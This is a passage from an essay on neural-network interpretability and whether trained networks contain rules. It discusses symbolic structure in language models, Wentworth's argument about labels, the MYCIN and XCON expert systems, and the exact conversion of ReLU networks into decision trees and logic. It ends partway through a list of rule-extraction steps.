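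McCoy and colleagues take the edits' high success rate as evidence that the model relies on symbolic structure, and the shortfall from 100% as evidence that the structure is only approximate. The second inference is less secure, because an edit can also fail when the researchers have estimated a vector badly or chosen the wrong positions. Stronger evidence that the structure is approximate comes from a separate model they trained to reconstruct sentences from the vectors that GPT-OSS produces at the final full stop. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the researchers' idealised symbolic versions. This second model had learned from the real vectors, so they must contain the symbolic structure, mixed with something that obscures it.

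Even so, a network with symbolic structure may not follow rules. McCoy and colleagues describe how the networks represent information, but leave for future work how a network produces these vectors and how its later layers process them. A model could represent "clever" as describing the subject and then predict its next word by a process that nobody could usefully write as if-then statements.

### Learned vectors in place of symbols

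Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, argue that networks have an advantage over symbol systems because they use vectors. In a symbol system, "Tuesday" and "Thursday" are two different labels, and any similarity between them has to be stated separately. In a network, they explain, the two days can have similar vectors and so similar effects on the rest of the computation. For example, a rule system that contains "if it is Tuesday, the museum opens late" can conclude nothing about Thursday from that rule alone. A network that has learned this about Tuesday may automatically extend it to Thursday, which helps if the museum keeps the same hours on both days and causes an error if it doesn't.

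Bengio and colleagues think this kind of intuitive analogy is the main way people reason, and that step-by-step logic developed much later. They list tasks that people solve by deliberate steps among the future challenges for deep learning. They are therefore contrasting two ways of building AI, without ruling out that a trained network could acquire something like rules.

Browning and LeCun, in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, apply a similar idea to symbols. On the view they set out against Marcus, people invented symbols to communicate and coordinate, and individuals learn to use them much as they learn other skills. A network could learn the same skill from examples, without a built-in module for manipulating symbols. The aim would be for it to use symbols competently in the world, not to manipulate them internally. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) presents a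 related hypothesis that symbols help people describe and justify their thinking, while patterns of neural activity do the thinking itself.

Browning and LeCun mainly ask whether people must build symbol manipulation into a system or the system can learn it. What a trained network contains is a separate question. A network that learned to manipulate symbols might do so through an internal mechanism that follows rules. This would support their view of learning but contradict the view that networks work without rules.

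In 2019, the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording asked what it would mean to understand a neural network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They argued that the code is far easier to understand than the trained network, and conjectured that the rules by which brains develop and learn are likewise easier to understand than the brains that result. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) summarises this approach as describing a network's architecture, objective and learning algorithm, from which its specific computations emerge.

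The same review considers whether the trained network might still have a more compact description, since only certain sets of weights perform well. It also notes that the short recipe leaves out the training data, which is very long. In Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment, for example, the two networks had the same recipe and differed only in their training data. The recipe explains how each network came about, but it does not by itself show which one learned a rule.

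Griffiths and colleagues try to accommodate both symbols and networks using the vision scientist David Marr's levels of explanation. They assign symbolic systems to the computational level, which specifies the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, and networks to the algorithmic level, which specifies the representations and steps the system uses. For addition, the rules of arithmetic would define the correct answers, and a network might approximate those answers by quite different steps.

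Their main argument is that networks now show behaviour that people once took as evidence of symbols in the mind. For instance, about 67% of the sentences that the language model GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure not found in its training data. If a network without symbols can do this, the same ability in people is no longer good evidence that human thought is symbolic.

The argument works only if the network has no symbols inside. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks might produce such behaviour by implementing symbolic systems, and expect the truth to lie somewhere between that and having no symbols at all. McCoy, one of those colleagues, and his 2026 co-authors go further and conclude that symbols also play a part in the networks' internal processing. If they are right, what GPT-2 and its successors can do no longer counts against symbols in the human mind, and the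 case that networks work without rules has to rest on what researchers find inside the networks.

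## The view that rule systems are no easier to read at the same size

People who hold the third view from the opening section think rule systems look readable because the usual examples, such as "if x is a penguin, then x eats fish", are small and people have given their parts English names. They think a rule system as large as a modern network, without such names, would be as hard to read as the network's weights, which nobody can look through to tell what the network will do. If they are right, the difficulty of reading a network is no evidence either way about whether it follows rules.

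### Deleting the labels

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, makes the argument with a diagram of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses to represent causes. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler. Either can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Written out with probabilities, the diagram is a product:

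P(season, sprinkler, rain, wet, slippery) = P(season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(rain | season) · P(wet | sprinkler, rain) · P(slippery | wet)

For example, P(slippery | wet) is the probability that the sidewalk is slippery given whether it is wet. If each variable has two possible values, the five factors need 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11 numbers, and a program can calculate all the other probabilities from those.

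The names play no part in the calculation, so a program that used random strings instead would give the same answers. With other names, the same code could describe how room temperature and exercise, which both vary with the season, affect sleep and so the next day's productivity. Wentworth calls the names "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after the programming language of much early AI. If "has feathers" becomes F1 in the opening section's rules about Olga, "is a bird" F2, and so on up to F6 for "eats fish", the interpreter still derives F6 from the three starting facts, but nobody reading the rules would guess that they are about penguins.

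Wentworth accepts the objection that connecting names with things in the world was never the job of a causal model, but replies that interpretability is about making this connection. When researchers find a neuron that responds reliably to trees, they have learned what part of a network stands for. To do the same for a causal model, they would have to remove the names and work out again what each node represents. He thinks nobody can do this any better than for a network, and a node named "tree" may not track trees. He suggests that we may be lucky that networks are ahead, because nobody is tempted to assume they know what unnamed units mean.

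This worry is much older than deep learning. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) mocked his own field for its "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine explains in an article of the same title that these are names, such as "understand" or "theorem", that describe what a programmer would like part of a program to do rather than what it does. Wentworth's argument goes further than McDermott's warning about names that promise too much, because it also applies to accurate names.

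The argument is right about the calculation, but the model's structure remains after the names are deleted. With that structure, the sprinkler model needs 11 numbers instead of the 31 in a full table. Even with random strings for names, a reader can see that the last variable depends on the others only through the one before it. Some names also record where a value comes from. If a rain gauge supplies the value of "rain", deleting the name loses a fact about how someone connected the system. Some parts of a neural network have known meanings too, since its programmers know which inputs are pixels and which outputs are words. The comparison works best for the parts between inputs and outputs, when a training procedure has created them and nobody has measured what they track.

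### Following the whole and understanding the parts

Lipton distinguishes two kinds of transparency that the argument from labels conflates. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a decision tree, for example, a branch might stand for patients whose blood pressure is above a certain value.

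Deleting the names destroys only decomposability. Someone with a pencil could still work through the 11 numbers in the sprinkler model without knowing what they stood for. A thousand pages of clearly worded rules would be decomposable but not simulatable, because a reader could understand any line but could not follow the whole. The view that readability comes from small size and human labels therefore combines two claims, that small size makes a model simulatable and that labels help to make it decomposable.

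Size can also be measured in more than one way. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have over a million endpoints (2²⁰), yet each prediction takes only 20 steps. Lipton suggests that simulatability may depend on either the total size of a model or the work needed for one prediction. He admits that what counts as "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacities are so limited that people could disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. By this standard, a model isn't readable just because it is written in a particular formalism.

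Labels don't guarantee that a part is easy to understand, either. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Lipton points out that when such a model predicts flu risk, the weight for flu vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also takes account of old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who relied on the input's name could therefore draw opposite conclusions from two such models about whether vaccination goes with a higher or lower risk of flu.

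### Whether the subject matter is to blame

1a3orn, whose essay against replacing neural networks came up earlier, argues that networks are hard to read because of what they learn, not because of their size or lack of labels. A network trained on images builds up from lines and curves to eyes and faces. Language covers far more than images do, because people write about things that exist, might exist or could not exist. 1a3orn therefore expects any model as capable as GPT-4 to be hard to read at first. In support, 1a3orn points out that researchers have reverse-engineered small networks with narrow tasks.

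The essay compares critics of networks to an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's huge tables of observations, calls them inscrutable and asks for some other way to study the sky. Kepler used those tables to find his laws. One commenter thought the comparison failed because engineers can choose how to build an AI, whereas astronomers can't choose how planets move. Another agreed that readable alternatives were probably hopeless but thought the essay made interpretation sound too easy, since networks add difficulties such as superposition and confused representations. 1a3orn accepted this criticism.

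The network that learned to add on a clock face supports the critic. Clock arithmetic is simple enough to program in one line, but the network used trigonometry, and researchers had to analyze its internal workings to find that out. The network was hard to read because of the solution that training found, not because the subject is complex. It seems better to say, as another commenter does, that the complexity of the subject sets a minimum for how hard a system is to read, and that a particular network can be far harder than that minimum.

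### Replies to the argument from labels

Some people who replied to Wentworth thought his title claimed too much. One imagined a task that takes N unnamed parameters in a deep network but only M in a probabilistic program. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the network is obviously harder to read. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the ratio is the same, but nobody can read either. This commenter would have preferred a title saying that systems of logic and probability can also be giant inscrutable messes.

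The objection is that even if the two are equally hard to read at the same size, this may be the wrong comparison, because people choose between systems that do the same job, and these may differ greatly in size. The commenter found it plausible that structured models need fewer parts, but nobody in the exchange offered measurements for a realistic task.

Another reply was that someone who builds a diagram directly knows from the start what procedure uses it. In Davis and King's terms, they know the interpreter even if they can't read the rules. If researchers discovered that a network was carrying out a standard method of probabilistic inference on an enormous, unreadable diagram, they would count that as great progress, even if they couldn't say what a single node meant. The answer to this was that if the inference procedure is left out of the comparison, a network and a diagram are both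 circuits that restrict which parts can affect which.

That answer compares the network with only half of the other system. Anyone who knows that a system performs probabilistic inference knows how it combines evidence, whatever the evidence is about. A network's arithmetic is equally well known, but, as discussed under training as programming, it is the same whatever the network has learned, so it reveals little about the task.

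A third participant disputed the slogan that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. The participant's counterexamples were the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan (a program that models how light forms an image) and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. These may be too complex for any one person to understand, but the participant considered them far more interpretable than learned networks. They are decomposable but not simulatable. However, people wrote them by hand, and the participant conceded that methods for generating such programs automatically were in their infancy.

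A sceptic doubted that people could build a readable model of the whole world, covering everything from the usual colour of tires to which inequality to try on a mathematical problem. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated than the readable ones built so far. The sceptic also wondered who would find English names for the hunches the physicist Edward Witten relies on when thinking about mathematics.

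The remaining reply was that neural networks are hard to read because they are learned. An engineer could build a readable one by deciding in advance what each neuron should mean and setting the weights accordingly. Other formalisms seem more readable because people usually write such systems by hand. This was meant as a criticism of Wentworth, but it supports the part of his argument that matters here. If learning causes the opacity, then rules that a program learned from data could be opaque too, and an opaque network could still contain rules. Someone else in the discussion said that a diagram with a billion nodes, produced by an algorithm, would obviously be a black box, because nobody would have written a billion labels.

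Expert systems offer a test of the other half of the reply. People wrote the rules by hand and named every part, and some of the systems grew large.

### How MYCIN explained itself

MYCIN, the medical system mentioned in the opening section, asked a doctor questions about a patient to identify an infection and choose a treatment. The doctor could respond to any question by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN answered. As it worked, MYCIN built a tree of its goals and recorded which rules it had tried for each one, whether they had succeeded and, if not, why they had failed. It treated WHY as a request for the rule that needed the doctor's answer and the goal that rule served, and it translated the rule into English. It could translate the rules because people had built them all from 60 basic functions, each with a template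 for its translation.

In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor entered WHY, it displayed the rule it was using and listed the conditions it had already established separately from the one it was asking about. It had established that the organism was rod-shaped, gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, that would be strong evidence, with a value of 0.8, that the organism belonged to a family called Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moved one step up the tree and showed that MYCIN needed the family to identify the organism. The command HOW moved down the tree. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited another rule. For the staining test, it cited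 one of the doctor's own earlier answers.

Unlike most explanations of networks, these explanations were faithful, because MYCIN displayed the same rules that it applied. The opening section's claim about use was therefore true of MYCIN by construction.

The labels also mattered more than Wentworth's argument implies. Replacing "burn patient" with a random string would have left the chain of deductions unchanged, but no doctor could have answered the question. MYCIN had no instruments, so it could get information about the patient only from someone who understood the words.

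### What MYCIN's rules left out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and was soon puzzled by a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. The drug binds to developing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, which people regard as a serious harm. MYCIN contained none of this information, so it could show that it was applying the rule but not why anyone should accept it.

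The gap became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he analyses what the rules left out. One rule applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition comes first so that MYCIN will not ask whether a small child is an alcoholic, but the rule does not state the fact about society behind that order. The order of the rules themselves often had no meaning. MYCIN tried them in the order in which people had entered them, and this was often the only reason it asked one question before another.

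Clancey calls the rules "links without labels". They connect one finding with another without recording whether the first causes the second, is a kind of it or is part of it. The knowledge base contained no explicit statement that E. coli is a bacterium. A doctor who reads "E. coli" supplies that fact without noticing, so the system appears to contain more knowledge than it does. Clancey had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later thought a better title would have described it as the team's representation of what three doctors knew.

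The missing reasons matter when a rule should not apply. If an infection could kill a child, a doctor who knows why the tetracycline rule exists may decide that stained teeth are the lesser harm. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, cite MYCIN as a well-known example of a class of systems whose explicit knowledge often leaves out its own limits. Learned models can have the same fault. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. Written as a rule, the pattern would be short and clear, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed urgent care would have given those patients less of the treatment that had protected them.

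MYCIN was still less opaque than a network. Its users could see what each rule did and lacked only the justification, whereas nobody can explain what most of a large network's weights do or justify them. Clancey found that doctors very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct. But MYCIN's rules, unlike a network's weights, had been written by people he could question, and he needed many hours with them to untangle the rules for a successor system, NEOMYCIN.

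By 1993, Clancey no longer thought that a representation could be transparent in itself. Following Etienne Wenger, he described a "glass box" as a relation between a design and the practices of a community. On this view, even a well-labelled rule is readable only to people who already know the field, which goes further than Wentworth's claim about labels.

### The growth of XCON

MYCIN's rules show what a reader may miss in a single rule, and XCON shows what can happen when there are thousands. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the components of their computers, and some orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. John McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes XCON, originally named R1, the rule-based program he developed to deal with this. (He is not the McDermott who wrote about wishful mnemonics.) The program corrected and completed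 each order, then drew diagrams of how the roughly 90 components of a typical system fitted together.

Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, reports that XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980, around 1,000 about a year later, and later 2,500. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. DEC had developed a new rule language, RIME, and was writing XCON's successor in it.

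These figures measure how often people changed the rules, not how well they could read them. DEC's products kept changing, so the rules would have needed constant revision even if everyone had understood them perfectly. Polit also attributes some of the early trouble to the staff, most of whom were new to AI and none of whom knew the language the program was written in. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system in any case.

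The figures also don't allow a comparison at the same size, because there is no obvious way to convert rules into weights. A single layer that connects 80 units to 80 others is tiny by modern standards, and it has 6,400 weights, slightly more than XCON had rules. But one rule may contain several named conditions and a named conclusion, so it holds much more information than one weight. Comparing the number of rules with the number of weights therefore understates XCON's size.

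XCON is still evidence that even handwritten, clearly named rules become hard to manage when there are enough of them. The difficulties appeared at a few thousand rules, far fewer than the billion nodes that one of the people who answered Wentworth imagined. Yet DEC's staff revised thousands of individual rules a year and kept the system working, whereas engineers usually change what a large network does by retraining it, which adjusts the weights automatically. DEC also designed a new rule language to make the system easier to maintain, so it evidently expected that, for the same task, the organisation of the rules would matter as well as their number.

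## Whether mathematical equivalence to rules settles the question

Nobody can say how many weights correspond to one of XCON's rules, but anyone who has the weights of a ReLU network can in principle write a list of if-then rules that produces the same output as the network for every possible input. The claim of equivalence from the opening section is therefore true of a large class of networks. However, the proof works whatever the network has learned, so equivalence alone can't tell us what a particular network has learned.

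### From a network to a list of rules

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, and two ReLU units whose outputs it adds up:

y = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

Call a unit "on" if its weighted sum is positive and "off" if it isn't. Two units have four patterns of on and off.

| Unit for a − b | Unit for b − a | When this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | a > b | y = a − b |
| off | on | b > a | y = b − a |
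| off | off | a = b | y = 0 |
| on | on | never | none |

The two units can't both be on, because a would have to be both larger and smaller than b. Each of the other three patterns is a rule whose conclusion is a linear formula (a weighted sum plus a constant). If a is 7 and b is 4, only the unit for a − b is on, and the output is 3. The three rules match the network's output for every pair of numbers and make it easy to see that the network computes the distance between a and b.

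The same method works for deeper networks. Once we know which units in the first layer are on, each unit's output is either zero or a weighted sum of the inputs. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of these outputs, which is itself a weighted sum of the original inputs, so whether that unit is on is a condition of the same kind. Repeating this for each layer up to the output gives one linear formula for each pattern of on and off units.

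Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, arranges these conditions in a tree. Each level tests one unit, and each endpoint holds the formula for one pattern. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, state the general theorem that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree that gives the same output on every input. They also translate the tree into propositional logic, the logic of statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". Each unit's condition becomes a statement, and each pattern becomes a series of these statements joined by "and".

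Aytekin claims the result for any activation function, but with smooth functions the network is a "tree" only in a loose sense. A smooth curve can't be divided into finitely many straight pieces, so even a single unit needs infinitely many branches. Aytekin concedes that this might not be useful.

### How long the list becomes

A tree that tests each of d units has up to 2ᵈ endpoints. Aytekin calls the tree for a first layer of 64 units "already intractable", since it could have 2⁶⁴ endpoints, or about 18 billion billion. With 100 units, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

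Many of these patterns may be impossible, like the one with both units on. If the network has only two inputs, each possible input is a point on a plane. Each unit in the first layer divides the plane along a straight line and is on for inputs on one side. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the hundredth line passes through at most 100 existing regions and splits each in two. The 100 lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the general formula, which for two inputs counts the ways to choose none, one or two of the lines: 1 + 100 + 4,950.

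The number is small only because there are two inputs. With ten inputs, the same formula gives about 19 trillion regions, and with 100 or more inputs, all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns can occur. Even an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs.

In theory, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick found that this rarely happens in practice. For a network with random weights, N units and a small number n of inputs, they expect about Nⁿ/n! regions, however many layers the units form. Their networks with three layers of 32 units and two inputs started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, as predicted. When they trained these networks to memorise random labels for random points, a task where extra regions should help, the number of regions rose by only a small factor.

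They also trained networks on handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, and counted the regions along lines and planes through the space of possible images. The number again changed little. But we can infer little about the size of the full list from a count on a plane. For a network with fewer units than inputs, their theorem doesn't rule out any of the possible patterns.

Exact conversion works best for small controllers with few inputs. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) converted networks that drive a simulated car up a hill, using two inputs, or balance a pole on a cart, using four. Their method adds a branch only if both of its outcomes are still possible. In their smallest example, a network with one hidden unit and three possible actions becomes a tree with three endpoints. The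 tree selects the third action if the second input exceeds 0.001 and the first action otherwise.

Every conversion took less than a minute. Chang and colleagues used the trees to verify the controllers, for example by proving that the car reaches the top from every starting point in a given range. Verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network for the car, and up to twice as fast for the pole. An exact equivalent can therefore be useful for automated checking even if nobody reads it. For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the size of these trees grows only polynomially with the width of the layers. But the number of inputs appears in the exponent, so this is little help with images or text, which have many inputs.

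Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, obtained an even more readable rule for a version of the car problem. Their network had one hidden unit, and they summarised its behaviour as follows: push left while the car is rolling left, and push right otherwise. This rule is not exactly equivalent to the network. Even with a single unit, they had to drop the terms that mattered less than the car's velocity to make the rule readable, and the average reward fell from 92.8 to 92.2, where 90 counts as solving the problem.

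They also trained controllers with 32 units for eight tasks. Such a network has over four billion possible patterns, but in 100 runs of a task it used only about 200 to 5,000 of them. Removing the unused branches makes the tree far smaller but no longer guarantees equivalence, because the network may use other patterns in new situations. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) also starts from a network's individual decisions and turns each into a path through a tree.

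### What the conditions mean

Size isn't the only obstacle to reading an exact list. Orfanos and Lelis work through a network with two inputs and three hidden units. For one of its patterns, the rule is:

If −2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4 ≤ 0, and 0.2x₁ + 2.0x₂ + 0.6 ≤ 0, and 1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2 > 0, then y = 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84.

For x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, all three conditions hold, and both the rule and the network give 3.5. The rule is correct, but each of its conditions mixes both inputs. In a network that classifies 784-pixel images, every condition could be a weighted sum of all the pixels. A condition such as "x has feathers" names a property people already recognise, but a weighted sum of pixels need not correspond to any such property. In Lipton's terms, a long list of these rules is neither simulatable nor decomposable.

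Villani and McBurney are more optimistic. They call the tree a "white-box" model and think computing it lets people fully comprehend the network's behaviour, though they admit that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge. They seem to assume that expressing a network as rules is enough to make it understandable. Orfanos and Lelis are more careful. Like earlier researchers, they assumed that their trees were readable, but they say they did not test this.

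Penalising large weights during training can simplify the conditions, because it pushes some weights to zero and so removes the corresponding inputs from them. According to Orfanos and Lelis, this is effective when a network has a single hidden layer. In deeper networks, a condition combines the weights of several layers, so an input is less likely to drop out.

### Fuzzy rules and first-order logic

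Networks with smooth units can also be translated exactly into rules. In "Are artificial neural networks black boxes?" (1997), Benítez, Castro and Requena proved that a network with one hidden layer of logistic units is equivalent to a system of fuzzy rules. A condition in a fuzzy rule can hold to any degree between 0 and 1, so "x is large" might hold to degree 0.7. Their system needs only one rule per hidden unit for each output. The unit's activity is the degree to which the rule's condition holds, and the rule contributes to the output in proportion to that degree.

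To split a unit's condition into separate conditions for its inputs, they had to invent a connective, which they called "interactive or". It converts the degree to which each condition holds into odds, multiplies the odds and converts the result back into a degree. If two inputs contribute 1 and 2 to a unit's weighted sum, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns these contributions into degrees of 0.73 and 0.88. The interactive or combines them into 0.95, exactly the output of a logistic unit for a sum of 3. It combines 0.73 and 0.12 into 0.27, which lies between the two. An ordinary fuzzy "and" never gives more than the smaller degree, and an ordinary "or" never gives less than the larger one, so the new connective is neither. A reader who knows what "and" and "or" mean still has to learn how these rules work.

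The 1997 method can produce unnatural rules. With a weight of 0.5, for example, it gives a condition like "x is greater than about 4.4", even if x never exceeds 1. Castro, Mantas and Benítez (2002) proposed a different operator, which keeps the conditions within the range of the inputs. "Are artificial neural networks white boxes?" (Kolman and Margaliot, 2005) uses a more standard type of fuzzy system, but it has a rule for every combination of the hidden units' states, or 2^m rules for m units. A network with 100 hidden units can therefore be written as 100 rules with an unfamiliar connective or as 2¹⁰⁰ rules with familiar ones.

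Transformers don't fit the tree construction directly, because attention multiplies activations by one another instead of only adding them up. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal found a different equivalent for them in "A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers" (2023). They proved that first-order logic can express any log-precision transformer if the quantifier "for at least half of the positions" is added to the usual "for every position" and "there is a position". For example, the extended logic can state that at least half of the positions in a string hold an a, at least half hold a b, and no b comes before an a. This statement is true of ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, and false of all other strings.

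A sentence is either true or false, so it captures one yes-or-no output of the transformer, such as whether "cat" gets the highest score as the next token. The theorem also assumes that the number of bits the transformer uses for each number grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the length adds only a constant number of bits. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits grow because, with a fixed number, a head that spreads its attention evenly over a long enough input would give each token a share too small to represent.

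By this theorem, every transformer of this kind has an equivalent sentence in the logic, though some sentences may have no equivalent transformer. So if no sentence of the logic expresses a task, no transformer of this kind can perform it in a single pass, however well it is trained. The theorem is much less informative about any particular transformer than about the class, because the proof encodes the transformer's own arithmetic in the logic. The resulting sentence need not contain anything as readable as "no b comes before an a", let alone "if x is a bird".

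### Trained and random networks

These proofs apply even to an untrained network with random weights. They also apply to the image classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels, where there was no rule to learn. An exact list of rules exists for that classifier, as it does for the one trained on real labels, so the existence of such a list is not evidence about what training achieved.

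Counting the rules doesn't help much either. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the number of regions after training was close to the number before training, even for networks that had memorised random data. The number depended mainly on how many units the network had.

The equivalence also gives no reason to regard the rules as more fundamental than the network. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, study networks whose output is constant within each region. They prove that every such network can be represented as a decision tree with weighted sums as conditions, and vice versa. Someone could equally cite this result to argue that these networks are really trees or that the trees are really networks.

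But a network and its equivalent tree can differ greatly in size. Lee and Jaakkola show that M units can represent a tree with 2^M endpoints, because the endpoints share the same weights. Writing out the tree gives each endpoint its own copy of the shared weights, much like replacing the carrying procedure in addition with a table of 10,000 sums. In Furman's view, this kind of reuse makes a program compact, so an exact tree may hide the structure that would show that a network contains a program.

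Unlike a table of sums, the tree seems to describe more than inputs and outputs, because each condition comes from a real unit. Changing a unit's weights changes the corresponding conditions, so the network does use these rules in some sense. But a random network uses its rules in the same sense. In both networks, the rules restate the arithmetic of the units, and the question is whether the trained network has learned rules about the task.

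### Why a short equivalent would be informative

A better defence drops the claim that equivalence alone matters and appeals to the length of the rules. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, shows that propositional logic can describe feedforward networks to any desired precision, and concludes that networks and logical systems differ mainly in complexity. The equivalent rules may be no easier to interpret than the network. As the rules become more complex, they come closer to a mere transcription of the weights. But if a few conditions predict the network's output with high fidelity, Odense thinks the investigator has found abstract concepts that the network uses.

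A counting argument shows that few functions have short equivalent descriptions. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to set 20 yes-or-no inputs. A yes-or-no function has one of two outputs for each setting, so there are 2 to the power of about a million such functions. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of at most 1,000 bits, so almost none of these functions can have one. Finding a description that short for a trained network would be a substantial discovery about the function it computes.

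Aytekin gives a small example of what a short list can reveal. A network with four hidden units learned to approximate y = x² from 5,000 examples with x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its units allow 16 patterns, but most are impossible. For instance, x can't be below −1.16 and above 0.32 at the same time. Only five rules remain:

- If x is below −1.16, then y = −3.67x − 3.22.
- If x is between −1.16 and 0.11, then y = −1.00x − 0.12.
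- If x is between 0.11 and 0.32, then y = 2.37x − 0.50.
- If x is between 0.32 and 1, then y = 0.55x + 0.09.
- If x is above 1, then y = 3.47x − 2.83.

This exact list of rules is useful because it lets readers see that the network did not learn the rule "multiply x by itself". The network gives −0.22 for x = 0.1 and −0.02 for x = −0.1, although the two numbers have the same square and no square is negative. For x = 10, far outside the training range, it gives about 32 instead of 100. Aytekin concludes that the network hasn't grasped the symmetry of the problem.

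A short equivalent still needs careful interpretation, partly because even an untrained network can have one. Hanin and Rolnick cite research showing that wide ReLU networks with random weights are biased towards simple functions. An untrained network that gives almost the same answer to every input, for example, would have a very short description. To learn what training achieved, investigators would need a short description that also accounts for the network's success at the task, and they would have to compare it with descriptions of random networks.

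Length also depends on the language of the rules. Suppose a network reports whether an odd number of its 20 yes-or-no inputs are "yes". A decision tree that tests one input at a time needs over a million endpoints, because changing any input changes the answer. If rules can test the number of yeses, 21 are enough, one for each possible number. So a short program may exist even if no one has found a short tree. The programs that Orfanos and Lelis obtain, for example, have no loops, so they can't express an instruction such as "repeat this for every column". Other researchers use languages closer to a network's operations, such as RASP, a family of small programming languages modelled on the transformer.

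Finding a short set of rules equivalent to a network also doesn't settle how the network works. The carrying rule is shorter than the table of 10,000 sums and gives the same answers, but looking up a sum in the table involves no carrying. Odense infers which concepts a network uses from a few predictive conditions. This inference is safest when the conditions are themselves states of the network.

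One of Odense's own results has this form. He trained an image network to recognise people in a small set of face photographs. The network's last layer received 256 values, but a rule with five conditions reproduced its decisions about one person on all the examples. The rule is to answer yes if at least three of the conditions hold. Each condition is that a particular hidden unit's activity is above or below a threshold. The rule is short and refers to real parts of the network, although Odense attributes some of its success to the small dataset. He had to use other methods to investigate what the five units respond to. These highlighted regions such as the jaw and the shoulders but did not yield a clear label for any of the units.

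## Whether rules extracted from classifiers are both faithful and short

Odense's rule for recognising one person from five hidden units is short and agrees with the network on every example. Finding similar rules throughout most trained networks would strongly support the claim that networks contain rules. Researchers have looked for them mainly in classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* distinguishes two main approaches. Decompositional methods write rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine these into rules that derive the answer from the inputs. Pedagogical methods use only the network's answers.

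### Turning each unit into rules

A unit might have five inputs, each either 0 or 1 and with a weight of 2, and fire if the weighted total exceeds 5. Two active inputs give 4 and three give 6, so the unit fires when at least three inputs are active. Expressing this takes ten ordinary if-then rules, such as "if A, B and C, then fire", one for each way of choosing three inputs from five. It takes only one M-of-N rule, which fires when at least M of N listed conditions hold: "if 3 of A, B, C, D and E, then fire". For a unit that needs at least ten of 20 inputs to be active, the ordinary list has 184,756 rules, while one M-of-N rule is still enough.

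*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) built an extraction method on this idea. A program called KBANN set the networks' starting weights from rules written by experts, rather than at random. It turned each condition and conclusion into a unit, with strong connections wherever a rule linked them. It also added weak connections so that training could bring in information the experts had missed. Training on examples then corrected the weights.

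To get rules back out, Towell and Shavlik assumed that every unit is almost fully on or off. They also assumed that training had not changed what the units stood for, so that the experts' names still applied. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Sort each unit's incoming connections into groups with similar weights.
2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that make no difference to whether the unit fires.
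4. Retrain the thresholds alone, because the earlier steps may have changed when units fire.
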